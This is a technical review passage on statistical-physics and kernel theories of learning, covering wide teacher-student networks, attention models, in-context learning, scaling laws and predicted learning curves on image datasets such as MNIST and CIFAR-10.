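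Some kernel methods, such as the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), learn features. The RFM uses the labels to find the important directions of the input space and adapts its kernel to them. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, compared it with two-layer networks on mixtures where the label depends on a different direction in each cluster. With one or two clusters, the RFM performed about as well as the networks and much better than a fixed kernel. As the number of clusters grew, its advantage over the fixed kernel shrank and the networks outperformed it. The RFM finds one set of directions for all inputs, and with many clusters that set is no longer small. In the networks, many neurons aligned with the centre and the relevant direction of a single cluster, although the training data did not identify which cluster each input came from.

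### Clusters that move apart as d grows

The other way to close the gap is to increase s. When n is proportional to d, the estimate d²/s⁴ implies that s must grow at least like d^(1/4). Refinetti and colleagues studied faster growth, with s growing like √d. In that case, the errors of the network and of random features both go to zero, because the means t no longer shrink and the activation acts on them non-linearly. They also separated the clusters widely along one coordinate while keeping the distance along the other fixed. Random features then did better than chance, but their error settled above the network's and did not fall as d grew.

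Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, proved a bound on the number of examples a network needs when s grows like √d. In their model the clusters are groups of coordinates, not groups of inputs. Each of N groups has a hidden bit with value +1 or −1, and every coordinate in the group is a noisy copy of that bit. The label can be any function of the N bits. If there are two equally strong groups, the noise is Gaussian and the label is the product of the two bits, the model is the exclusive-or mixture. Every coordinate contains some signal, so the squared length of the centres grows in proportion to d.

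With N fixed, a two-layer network learns the label from a number of examples that grows only like a power of log d. Two inputs with the same hidden bits have an inner product of order d, while the noise contributes only about √d, so a single example shows almost exactly where its cluster is. Adding coordinates only adds copies of the same few bits, which doesn't make the task harder. The theorem doesn't establish an advantage over kernels, since d²/s⁴ doesn't grow with d either when s is proportional to √d.

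The proof simplifies training to one large gradient step on the first layer, followed by training the output layer alone. It also requires a polynomial activation of degree at least 2ᴺ and a width of order 2ᴺ, which is why N must stay fixed. For groups of equal size whose coordinates are ±1 copies of the hidden bits, a second theorem allows a much weaker signal, with s² as small as a power of log d. The required number of examples then rises from logarithmic back to roughly d.

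In experiments, Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers together, with the product of three hidden bits as the label. Once d was large enough, the number of examples needed barely changed with d, for both ±1 and Gaussian coordinates. They also trained a network to recognise three types of blood cell from gene activity. The learning curves nearly coincided for any number of genes from 200 upwards, as expected if many genes carry the same information. However, the cell types are already well separated in these data, so the experiment tests the effect of redundant coordinates but not the ability to learn an exclusive-or rule.

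## Wide networks and attention layers taught by their own kind

A network with a few hidden neurons has only a few directions of the input to learn, but networks used in practice have hidden layers about as wide as their input. If the width K grows in proportion to the input dimension d, a two-layer network has Kd hidden weights, a number that grows like d². The number of examples n has to grow at the same rate, so the natural measure of the amount of data is n/d².

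The teacher in this setting is

y = (1/√K) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(w*ᵢ·x/√d) + noise of variance Δ,

with K random weight vectors w*ᵢ and output weights vᵢ of mean square one. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student has the same form. Earlier theories of wide networks kept the hidden layer fixed, used a linear or quadratic activation, or stopped at n proportional to d. For one hidden layer, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, removed these restrictions. A second paper, by Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), *Statistical physics of deep learning*, refined the theory and extended it to several hidden layers. Physical Review X published it in 2026.

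### Learning without finding the neurons

Any activation can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, σ(z) = μ0 + μ1z + (μ2/2)(z² − 1) + higher terms. Adding up the neurons splits the teacher's output into

- a linear part, which depends on the vector Σ vᵢw*ᵢ with d entries;
- a quadratic part, which depends on the matrix Σ vᵢw*ᵢw*ᵢᵀ with about d²/2 distinct entries;
- cubic and higher parts, which depend on arrays with at least d³/6 or so distinct entries.

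With n proportional to d², a student can learn the linear part perfectly and the quadratic part partially. The higher-order parts act as noise because there are far too few examples to learn their larger arrays entry by entry. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1.

For ReLU neurons whose output weights average zero, the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance of the teacher's output, the quadratic part for 23%, and the rest for 3%. A student can therefore predict well without identifying any of the teacher's neurons. The activation tanh(2z) has no quadratic part, and its linear part accounts for 84% of the variance. The error stays at the remaining 16% throughout the universal phase, however many examples the student gets.

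### The jump to specialisation

The same Kd weights determine all the higher parts, so these parts do not have d³ independent entries. A student that finds the vectors w*ᵢ learns every part at once. Above a critical value of n/d², this specialised solution dominates the posterior, and the Bayes-optimal error drops. For ReLU, Gaussian hidden weights, equal output weights, K = d/2 and Δ = 0.1, the first paper puts this transition at n/d² ≈ 5.54, or about 11 examples per hidden weight.

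If the output weights differ, the neurons with the largest ones specialise first, because they affect the labels most. Output weights of ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 give two transitions, and the first lowers the error more. Gaussian output weights give a continuous sequence of transitions, which starts at a smaller n/d² than the jump for equal weights.

A quadratic activation with Gaussian hidden weights is an exception. If the output weights are equal, the labels depend on the hidden weights only through Σ w*ᵢw*ᵢᵀ. Rotating the neurons into one another leaves this matrix unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the individual neurons' weights.

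### The heuristic steps and the simulations

The calculation uses the replica method and starts from an assumption: on a fresh input, the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal error is then the variance of the teacher's noiseless output minus its covariance with the output of one such student. For μ0 = 0 this covariance is

μ1² + (μ2²/2)R + E[v²g(Q(v))], with g(x) = Σ μⱼ²xʲ/j! over j ≥ 3.

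R is the overlap between the quadratic matrices of student and teacher, and Q(v) is the overlap between neurons with output weight v. In the universal phase, Q is zero.

The reduction to these two kinds of overlap also assumes that each student neuron aligns with at most one teacher neuron. Its overlaps with the others are then about 1/√d. The covariance sums over K² such pairs with a factor 1/K, so the squares of these small overlaps contribute about K/d, which stays finite. Their cubes contribute at most K/d^(3/2), which vanishes.

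The hardest step is counting the weight matrices that have a given R, because R involves products of four weights. Barbier and colleagues replace the true distribution of the quadratic matrix with a simpler one that has the same second moment. They then use random matrix theory to compute the count from the problem of recovering a matrix from a noisy copy. This step may be only approximate. It is not needed when μ2 = 0, and they conjecture that the theory is then exact for one hidden layer.

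The theory may be inaccurate for the quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, a case with a rigorous solution. Its equations seem to favour a specialised solution when K is below about d, although none should exist. This solution and the competing one differ in free entropy by at most about 1%, and Barbier and colleagues could not tell whether the error came from the theory or from solving its equations numerically.

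They tested the predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights from the posterior. In 200 dimensions, runs started at the teacher's weights closely followed the error of the specialised solution. This confirms the error but not the location of the jump, because such runs stay in the specialised solution even where it does not dominate. A version of message passing that cannot specialise followed the universal curve on both sides of the jump. The Gaussian assumption also held up well in a direct test with d = 300. They then used a random tanh(2z) teacher to label handwritten digits shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels. The error agreed with the theory for Gaussian inputs of the same covariance, except with few examples.

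### More than one hidden layer

For networks with two hidden layers, the theory covers activations without a quadratic part. When the output weights are Gaussian, the first hidden layer specialises before the second. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix, just as it can learn the quadratic matrix of a shallow teacher without finding its neurons. When the output weights are equal, the student learns the second layer and the product together in one sharp transition.

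For three or more hidden layers, the published equations require an activation with no linear part either. This excludes the usual activations but makes the effect of depth easy to see. Scale the activation so that g(1) = 1, and take equal output weights. With three layers, the correlation between the outputs of student and teacher is

g(Q₃·g(Q₂·g(Q₁))),

where Qₗ is the overlap in layer l. Because g starts at the cubic term, g(x) is at most x³. If every overlap is 0.9, the correlation is at most 0.73 for one hidden layer, 0.28 for two and 0.016 for three. Small errors in the early layers therefore ruin the output of a deep network. All layers specialise at the same n/d² in this model, but the overlaps are smaller in later layers, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer. The simulations behind these results are small, with d = 50 for most points and d = 30 for some of those with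 three layers.

### Where gradient training stops

The specialised solution is the best possible one, but training from random weights may not reach it. Barbier and colleagues ran Monte Carlo and Adam, a form of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. When the teacher's output weights took only a few values, both methods quickly reached a plateau set by the universal solution, and the number of steps needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d. For Gaussian output weights, the experiments did not settle whether specialisation is hard.

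A single draw from the posterior has twice the error of the posterior mean, because the draw and the teacher deviate from that mean independently and by the same amount on average. An average over s draws has (s + 1)/s times the optimal error. For ReLU, Adam's error plateaued at twice the universal error, as it would for a single unspecialised draw. A student five times as wide as the teacher reached about 6/5 of the universal error, as if it averaged five draws. The extra width removed most of the excess error of a single network but did not help the student specialise. For tanh(2z), where only the linear part is learnable without specialisation, Adam came close to the universal error even at the teacher's width.

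With two hidden layers, Monte Carlo got stuck at a better point, where only the first layer had specialised, while Adam stayed at the universal error. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that, for one hidden layer, no method can get below the universal error in time polynomial in d. According to Foffano, in *How AI Learns*, the group now plans to study whether practical training algorithms can reach the optimum.

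### Neurons learned one at a time

The error of trained networks often falls as a power of the amount of data, a pattern known as a scaling law. In kernel regression, such laws can come from the spectrum of the input covariance. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive a scaling law for isotropic Gaussian inputs, where it comes from differences in importance among the teacher's neurons. The teacher's output weights vᵢ decay as i^(−β) with β > 1/2, their squares sum to one, and the sum over neurons has no factor 1/√K. The activation again has no quadratic part.

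Instead of replicas, they use a leave-one-out argument. Pick neuron i and subtract from each label what the student already knows about the other neurons. The remaining uncertainty about them acts as extra noise, whose variance is nearly the total error ε. Finding w*ᵢ is then a problem with a single neuron and signal-to-noise ratio

(n/d)·vᵢ²/(Δ + ε).

The student can learn the neuron only if this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. For the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, the threshold is about 1.46, where the overlap jumps from zero to about 0.64. As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold in order of importance, and the error falls in steps.

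The scaling law is the sum of these steps. Neuron i becomes learnable when n/d is of order i^(2β), so the number of learnable neurons is K_c ∼ (n/d)^(1/(2β)). Each learned neuron contributes an error of order d/n, and each unlearned one contributes about vᵢ². For a teacher with many more than K_c neurons, both groups add up to the same order, and

ε ∼ K_c·d/n ∼ (n/d)^(1/(2β) − 1).

With β = 1, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of learnable neurons and halves the error. Once n exceeds about K^(2β)·d, all K neurons are learnable and the error falls like 1/n. With two hidden layers of widths K₁ and K₂, once n is well above K₁d, the error falls like K₁d/n whatever the output weights are.

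The argument assumes that the extra noise is Gaussian and that the overlaps do not fluctuate. Monte Carlo simulations agreed with the predicted errors and overlaps, but they started with the K_c most important neurons at the teacher's values, so they did not test the predicted value of K_c.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam, for a teacher with K = 100, d = 200 and β = 1. With limited data, a student of width close to K_c had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student's extra neurons fitted noise. At well-chosen widths, the error scaled with roughly the same powers of n as the Bayes-optimal error, although the least important 5% or so of the neurons remained unlearned at large n.

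They attribute the matching powers to Adam learning neurons in the same order but needing a signal-to-noise ratio higher by a constant factor. They have not proved this, and it may fail at larger d. For the cubic activation, the one-neuron problem is equivalent to recovering a direction from a noisy three-way array, for which the best known efficient algorithms need a signal-to-noise ratio that grows with d.

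### A teacher built from an attention layer

An attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate the words of a text to one another, also contains a large trainable matrix. Its input is a sequence of T tokens, vectors x₁, …, x_T in d dimensions that stand for words or parts of words. The layer assigns a score to every pair,

h_ab = x_aᵀSx_b/√d,

and a softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the simplest version S is proportional to WWᵀ, where W is a d × r matrix. In the general form, S is a product of two different matrices, for the queries and the keys.

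Cui treats attention with fixed r as a case of the sequence multi-index model, in which the label depends on the projections of each token onto a fixed number of weight vectors. A number of examples proportional to d is then enough. In practice r is often comparable with d. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) covers that case with a teacher that labels Gaussian tokens through a full d × d matrix S*. The teacher subtracts the mean from the scores h_aa and uses the T × T table of softmax weights as the label. The number of sequences n grows like d² while T stays fixed.

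For the softmax teacher, the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at a finite number of sequences. For r ≤ d it is

n = (dr − r²/2)/(T(T + 1)/2 − 1).

The numerator is the number of free parameters in a symmetric matrix of rank r, to leading order. The denominator is the number of independent values in one label. A symmetric table of scores has T(T + 1)/2 entries, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged, so the label has one fewer independent value. For d = 100, r = 50 and two tokens, there are 3,750 unknowns and two values per sequence, so 1,875 sequences are enough. The Bayes-optimal estimation error is the same for any finite softmax sharpness.

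In the limit of infinite sharpness, each row of the label indicates only which token has the highest score. For two tokens, the error in S* then stays positive at every value of n/d² and falls roughly in inverse proportion to that ratio, as the test error does for a perceptron with Gaussian weights. If r is much smaller than d, the student learns nothing about S* until n reaches about 0.563dr.

Message passing matched the errors predicted by the replica formulas in simulations with d = 100. The formulas extend in principle to stacks of attention layers, but evaluating them then requires recovering several matrices from noise that is correlated across the matrices, a problem that is still unsolved.

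### Gradient descent on attention

Boncoraglio and colleagues also trained W with Adam on softmax labels. Single runs had a higher error than the Bayes-optimal estimator, but averaging the matrices WWᵀ from runs with different random starts gave an error compatible with the optimum. Both the single runs and the average appeared to recover S* perfectly from the Bayes-optimal threshold onwards, which nobody has yet explained. Because the labels depend on W only through WWᵀ, the student has no individual neurons to find, which removes one obstacle of wide networks.

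These runs reused a fixed training set, whereas Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, analysed online stochastic gradient descent. For Gaussian tokens, the scores are jointly Gaussian in the limit when the rank grows with d, so the expected loss depends only on a few traces, such as Tr(SS*)/d. These traces are not enough to describe training, because a gradient step multiplies W by a combination of S and S*. The change in Tr(SS*) therefore involves traces of products of three matrices, whose changes involve products of four, and so on. Xu and colleagues proved that this infinite system describes training in the limit, given enough weight decay, and that the error from keeping only finitely many traces shrinks exponentially as more are kept.

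The way one writes S affects whether training gets started:

- If training adjusts the entries of S directly, the student can remain at chance level even with about d² log d examples.
- If S = WWᵀ, about d² log d examples are enough to do better than chance, under a mild condition.
- If S = UVᵀ with separate matrices U and V, the average score changes quickly at first while the overlaps barely move. The student then gets away from chance with about d² log d examples only if this early shift breaks the symmetry of the starting point.

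Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of WWᵀ to its lack of negative eigenvalues. Two random matrices of this kind always have a positive overlap, whereas random symmetric matrices with mean-zero entries have an overlap close to zero. The result concerns only the start of learning and does not show that online training reaches the Bayes-optimal error.

### A new teacher in every prompt

So far the teacher has been the same for all examples. In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a solvable version in which each prompt has its own teacher vector a. The prompt contains an unlabelled query x₀ and L examples labelled by f(a·x/√d), where f is a fixed nonlinear function. Pretraining uses N prompts, whose teachers come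 from a finite pool.

One of their two models, the feature learner, predicts

ŷ = φ(x₀ᵀWs), with s = (1/L) Σₗ yₗxₗ.

Pretraining fits the d × d matrix W and then the function φ. With enough prompts and a large enough pool, W approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. The model then takes the label-weighted average of the examples, the same rule that is optimal for two equal round clusters, as its estimate of the direction of a. If the labels are noiseless with mean zero and variance one, and μ1 = E[zf(z)], the correlation between x₀·s and the new teacher's sum is

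μ1/√(μ1² + d/L).

A context of about d examples is therefore enough to learn a useful direction, unless μ1 is zero, in which case the average contains no signal.

The other model, the kernel learner, applies fixed polynomial features to every input before attention. It must learn the parts of f separately, and the part of degree k requires a context of about dᵏ examples. In 100 dimensions, that is about 100 examples for the linear part and 10,000 for the quadratic part. The feature learner needs to learn only the direction of a, and φ then gives all parts of f together. Gu and colleagues proved these context lengths for extensive pretraining on many different tasks. Their error formulas for limited pretraining rely on the replica method and a Gaussian substitute for the data, and they agree closely with simulations.

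The feature learner also usually needs fewer pretraining prompts, because it trains a smaller matrix. The kernel learner can do better on tasks it saw during pretraining if the task pool is small and there are enough prompts, but low error on those tasks does not imply low error on new ones.

Even with unlimited pretraining, the feature learner does not learn optimally from the examples in the prompt, because its architecture can combine them only through the average s. For f(z) = sign(z), its error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by as much as that of plain averaging does for a perceptron teacher.

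## Predicting learning curves on image datasets

The formulas so far assume that we know the distribution of the inputs. We don't know it for photographs, but the error of ridge regression depends on only a few averages, which we can estimate from a large dataset. To test the formulas directly, we can calculate a learning curve from those averages and compare it with the errors of students trained on real images.

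### The Gaussian covariate model

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, by Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, proposes a model that is general enough for this test. The teacher and the student receive different features of the same input, a vector u with p entries for the teacher and a vector v with d entries for the student. Together, u and v are Gaussian with mean zero, and three covariance matrices describe them:

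- Ψ = E[uuᵀ], the covariance of the teacher's features;
- Ω = E[vvᵀ], the covariance of the student's features;
- Φ = E[uvᵀ], the covariance between the two.

The teacher produces the label from w*·u/√p, and the student fits w·v/√d to it by minimising a convex loss plus a convex penalty. The overlaps now include the covariances:

ρ = w*ᵀΨw*/p, q = ŵᵀΩŵ/d and m = w*ᵀΦŵ/√(pd).

The overlaps ρ, m and q determine the error, which is arccos(m/√(ρq))/π for sign labels and ρ − 2m + q for regression with mean squared error. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues used Gordon's inequality to prove that the overlaps solve a closed set of scalar equations when n, p and d grow in proportion. If u and v are the same isotropic Gaussian vector, the model is the ordinary teacher-student perceptron. Random features and the hidden manifold model are also special cases, in which the constants κ0, κ1 and κ* enter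 the covariances.

Real features are not Gaussian, but the paper conjectures that for many datasets and feature maps, the errors equal those of the Gaussian model with the same covariances.

### From a dataset to a predicted curve

A real dataset has labels but no teacher. To apply the model, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues imagine a linear teacher whose output w*·u/√p equals the label of every image in the dataset. Many choices of u and w* achieve this, but they all lead to the same prediction. With an ℓ2 penalty, the teacher enters the equations only through ρ and the vector Φᵀw*. For a linear teacher, ρ is the average of y², and Φᵀw* is, up to scale, the average of yv. The procedure therefore has three steps:

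1. Compute the student's features v for every image in the dataset, subtract their mean, and calculate Ω and the averages of y² and yv.
2. Solve the scalar equations for each training-set size n.
3. Train students on random subsets of n images and compare their errors with the prediction.

The first test used ridge regression with λ = 0.01 to separate even from odd digits in MNIST. One student received raw pixels, another received 1,953 random features with σ = erf, and a third received the 1,953 outputs of a scattering transform, which is a fixed sequence of wavelet filters. A fourth student used the kernel to which the random features converge as their number grows. In each case, the average error over ten training subsets followed the predicted curve, and the interpolation peak appeared where the theory predicted.

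For the second test, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,352 ReLU neurons on Fashion-MNIST to distinguish clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. They then removed the output layer and used the remaining network's features to fit a new one by ridge regression on subsets of the images. The predicted training and test errors closely matched the measured ones for features saved after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data. Training also made the features more redundant, reducing the rank of Ω from its full value to 380 after 200 passes. The output layer then has only 380 independent weights to determine, so the interpolation peak occurs at a smaller n.

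The measured test errors do not show how well these students would do on new images. The network had already trained on the whole dataset, and the students were tested on that same dataset, including the training subset. This has little effect on the comparison with the theory as long as n is a small fraction of the dataset, because the theory also treats the dataset as the entire population.

### Logistic regression on generated and real images

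For classification, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues began with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on CIFAR-10 to turn 100 independent Gaussian numbers into a realistic small colour picture. They labelled each generated picture with the sign of a second network's output. That network had learned to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes on the real CIFAR-10 images with about 75% accuracy.

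The student was logistic regression with a vanishing penalty, applied to the features of a third network at four stages of its training. A GAN can generate as many images as needed, so the covariances were computed from a million of them. The theory matched the test error and the training loss at all four stages. It also reproduced the unexpected result that features from the untrained network gave a lower test error than features from early in training.

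The theory did not accurately predict the learning curve of logistic regression on real images. The measured curve clearly differed from the prediction when the student learned to separate animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with λ = 0.01. For 2,048 training images, the distribution of the student's weighted sums also differed from the predicted Gaussian, especially in the tails. The theory still fitted the results for greyscale images from a GAN, but a network of the kind that the model assumes had labelled those images. The failure on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the real images, the real labels or both. Many sign teachers reproduce the labels of a dataset exactly, and Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues leave open whether one of these teachers would give a better prediction.

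### Why the square loss is forgiving

Ridge regression has an explicit solution,

ŵ = (λI + VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀy,

where the rows of V are the training features divided by √d. If we insert this into the expected squared error, the data appear only in traces of products of covariance matrices, some of them for the whole population and some for the training sample. In high dimensions, many different distributions with the same population covariances give the same values for these traces. The Marchenko–Pastur law, for example, does not require Gaussian inputs. For real images this argument is heuristic, though theorems cover some classes of data.

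No such formula exists for the logistic loss. The size of an example's effect on the weights depends nonlinearly on its weighted sum, so the whole distribution of the sums affects the result, including the tails that did not fit on CIFAR-10.

Whether the theory's prediction fits also depends on how the error is measured. The theory predicts the squared error of the ridge student for even and odd MNIST digits well. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues kept the same weights but counted how often the sign of the student's output was wrong, and the prediction no longer fitted. To see why, suppose the output has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. If output and label were jointly Gaussian, they would have opposite signs in arccos(0.8)/π, or 20%, of cases. But real labels are ±1. If the output is instead Gaussian around a separate mean for each label, with equal spreads and the means equally far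 from zero, the same correlation gives an error of only 9%. The squared error is the same in both cases because it depends only on the second moments.

### Large subsets and the limits of prediction

Even for the square loss, the prediction gets worse as n approaches the size of the dataset. The clearest example is separating 8s from 9s in a set of 7,000 MNIST images, using the kernel of a very wide network in the lazy regime. As n approached 7,000, the predicted error went to zero, but the measured error levelled off.

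The theory goes wrong here because it treats a finite dataset as the whole population. A kernel with more features than there are images can fit all 7,000 labels exactly, so in the estimated model the labels come from a noiseless teacher that the student can copy after about 7,000 examples. The function that fits those labels still makes mistakes on new images. The same problem appears at smaller n if the covariances are estimated from fewer images. When Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues reduced that number in a test on even and odd digits, the theory fit the experiment less well over a fixed range of n.

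The procedure uses the labels of all 70,000 images to predict the error of a student trained on 1,000, so the good fits are not forecasts. Anyone who has all the labels can train on them directly. The fits are evidence that a covariance matrix and one vector of label correlations determine the learning curve of ridge regression. A forecast would have to estimate these quantities from a small sample and predict the error for a larger one.

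### Kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x′) is an inner product between the feature vectors of two inputs, often with infinitely many features. We can choose these features to be uncorrelated. The k-th feature is then √ω_k·φ_k(x), where the functions φ_k have mean square one and the variances ω_k are the eigenvalues of the kernel for the given input distribution. If we treat the features as Gaussian, kernel ridge regression is a Gaussian covariate model in which teacher and student have the same features and Ω is diagonal.

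The equations for the overlaps then reduce to one equation for one unknown τ:

Σₖ ω_k/(ω_k + τ) + λ/τ = n.

If the target function has coefficient t_k on φ_k and the labels have noise of variance Δ, the expected squared error on a fresh noisy label is

[Σₖ (τ/(ω_k + τ))²·t_k² + Δ] · n/(n − Σₖ (ω_k/(ω_k + τ))²).

*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) lists about a dozen papers that derived this result in different ways. The student learns components of the target with ω_k far above the cutoff τ almost completely and hardly learns those with ω_k far below it. The first sum in the equation for τ is roughly the number of learned components, so the student can learn at most about n components from n examples. If d of the variances equal 1 and the rest are zero, the formula reduces to the two least-squares results for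 a linear teacher.

### Power-law spectra

For many datasets, the variances and coefficients fall roughly as powers of k. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) assumes ω_k = k^(−a) with a > 1 and t_k² = k^(−1−s) with s > 0, and derives how fast the error falls. A large a means the inputs vary mainly along a few features, and a large s means most of the target lies on the features with the highest variance.

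Suppose that the student learns the first N components. For s below 2a, the components it misses contribute an error of order N^(−s), and fitting noise contributes about ΔN/n. With a vanishing penalty, N is of order n, so the excess error is about

n^(−s) + Δ, up to constant factors.

Without a penalty, the excess error first falls like n^(−s) and then stops falling. A penalty reduces N, and the two contributions to the error balance when N is of order (n/Δ)^(1/(1+s)). With the best penalty, the excess error falls like n^(−s/(1+s)) once there are enough examples. If s is larger than 2a, 2a replaces s in both rates, because the error from ridge shrinkage in the leading components dominates.

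Classical learning theory had established the slower rate, while two papers from 2020 found the faster one. One of them attributed the difference to typical-case versus worst-case analysis, but Cui and colleagues showed that it comes from label noise. With s below 1, the effect of the noise becomes visible only when n reaches about Δ^(−1/s). For s = 0.36 and Δ = 0.01, this is several hundred thousand examples, up to a constant factor, so an experiment on a smaller dataset would show only the faster rate.

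The derivation takes the number of features to infinity before n. The existing theorems did not fully justify this order, but simulations with 10,000 Gaussian features agreed with the derivation. Cui and colleagues then measured the two exponents on real data, using the kernel matrix's eigenvalues and the labels. The values of s in the table follow from their measurements.

| Data | Kernel | a | s (little noise) | s/(1 + s) (noisy, best penalty) |
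|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | polynomial | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, even or odd | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or coat | polynomial | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Such small exponents mean slow learning. For MNIST with the polynomial kernel, halving the excess error takes about 7 times as many examples at the fast rate and about 14 times as many at the slow one.

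Cui and colleagues compared the predicted slopes with real learning curves, after adding Gaussian noise of known variance to the labels. Without a penalty, the agreement was good, and on Fashion-MNIST a single curve showed both the initial decline and the plateau. With the best penalty, the test is weaker because the fast and slow rates are so close, and for the superconductor data the two could not be told apart. In this form, the theory predicts only the slope of the curve, not its height, and the measured exponents depend somewhat on the range used to fit the power law.

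Here the power law for the kernel's eigenvalues is an assumption. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, instead started from the inputs and proved upper and lower bounds on the kernel's eigenvalues for Gaussian inputs whose variances differ between directions.

### Prediction from raw data statistics

Predicting the height of a curve as well requires the individual eigenvalues and functions φ_k. The usual method is to build a kernel matrix with one row per image and diagonalise it. Karkada and colleagues replaced this calculation with a formula that requires only the covariance of the raw pixels. The formula applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product.

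Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the images along their principal directions, and z₁, z₂, … the coordinates in those directions, scaled to variance one. For inputs of typical length, the kernel has a series expansion

K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ c_ℓ (x·x′)^ℓ/ℓ!.

Karkada and colleagues propose that the functions φ_k are products of Hermite polynomials in the coordinates z_i. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is c_ℓ times each γ_i raised to the product's degree in z_i. For example, the eigenvalue is c₁γ₁ for z₁, c₂γ₁γ₂ for z₁z₂, and c₂γ₁² for z₁² − 1.

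The idea is easiest to see for a single Gaussian coordinate and a Gaussian kernel much wider than the data. The kernel's features are then close to multiples of 1, x, x², and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The first eigenfunction is therefore almost constant and the second almost linear. The third is x² with its constant part removed, which is the second Hermite polynomial, and the higher ones are constructed in the same way. Karkada and colleagues proved two versions of this for Gaussian inputs with any number of coordinates, one for very wide Gaussian kernels and one for kernels whose coefficients c_ℓ fall very quickly.

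According to the formula, unequal variances strongly affect the order in which the student learns functions. For a Gaussian kernel, each additional degree in z_i multiplies the eigenvalue by γ_i divided by the squared width of the kernel. If this ratio is 0.1 for the first direction and 0.01 for the twentieth, then z₁² − 1 and z₂₀ have the same eigenvalue, and the student learns them with about the same number of examples. With round inputs, the student learns every linear function before any quadratic one, and the quadratic ones take about d² examples. When Karkada and colleagues replaced the real covariance with a round one, the predicted curves were clearly wrong.

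They tested the method on downsampled ImageNet pictures, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. When the targets were Hermite polynomials of the images, they needed only the pixel covariance to predict the learning curves and the number of examples required to reach a squared error of 0.5. The theory had no adjustable constants. Because the calculation uses no labels, this is a real prediction, but only for artificial targets.

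Predicting learning curves for real labels also requires the coefficients of the target on the polynomials. On real images, the polynomials overlap slightly because the pixels are not exactly Gaussian, and simple averages overestimate some of the coefficients. Karkada and colleagues removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees. They could then predict learning curves for several kernels from the same set of coefficients. But estimating those coefficients took 80,000 labelled images, so for real labels the method again explains the curve rather than forecasting it from a small sample. The method does avoid one source of error in predictions from a kernel matrix of 25,000 images, which became less accurate as n approached 25,000, for much the same reason as in the Gaussian covariate model.

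The approach assumes that the raw images are roughly Gaussian, a stronger assumption than the covariate model needs for ridge regression. It worked best on CIFAR-10, less well on SVHN, worse still on MNIST, whose leading coordinates are visibly non-Gaussian, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. The eigenvalue formula also breaks down for narrow kernels. Kernels with a cusp where the two inputs coincide, such as the Laplace kernel, need images that vary along many directions, roughly 20 or more by a standard measure of effective dimension. Karkada and colleagues therefore evened out the variances of the images and scaled each image to the same length in several experiments.

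The eigenvalues also helped predict how quickly networks that learn features train. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on polynomial targets, using a fresh batch at every step. On both Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-5m, the training time was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the target's eigenvalue, so the networks learned the polynomials in the same order as the kernel did.

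### Fitting a Gaussian mixture to real classes

The covariate model still fails on classification. A natural remedy is to give each class its own Gaussian, which keeps the labels at ±1 and lets the student's sums have a different mean and spread for each label. Loureiro and colleagues did this using their theorem on Gaussian mixtures. They divided MNIST into even and odd digits and Fashion-MNIST into clothes and accessories, estimated one mean and one covariance for each class, and compared the theorem's predictions for two clusters with the results of logistic regression on the real images.

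The predicted test errors and training losses agreed well with the measured ones on both MNIST (λ = 0.05) and Fashion-MNIST (λ = 1). They also agreed when the student received random features of the images instead of pixels, for several numbers of features. A mixture thus predicts classification errors well for even versus odd digits, where the single-Gaussian model got them wrong, even though one cluster has to represent five different digits. The two experiments used different losses, however. Loureiro and colleagues did not test real CIFAR-10 images, on which the covariate model had failed for logistic regression.

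In these fits the student is linear, so it depends on the classes having different means. Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, study the opposite extreme as a model of real image classes: two clusters with the same mean and different covariances Σ_A and Σ_B. The best classifier is then the sign of a quadratic function,

xᵀ(Σ_B⁻¹ − Σ_A⁻¹)x + constant,

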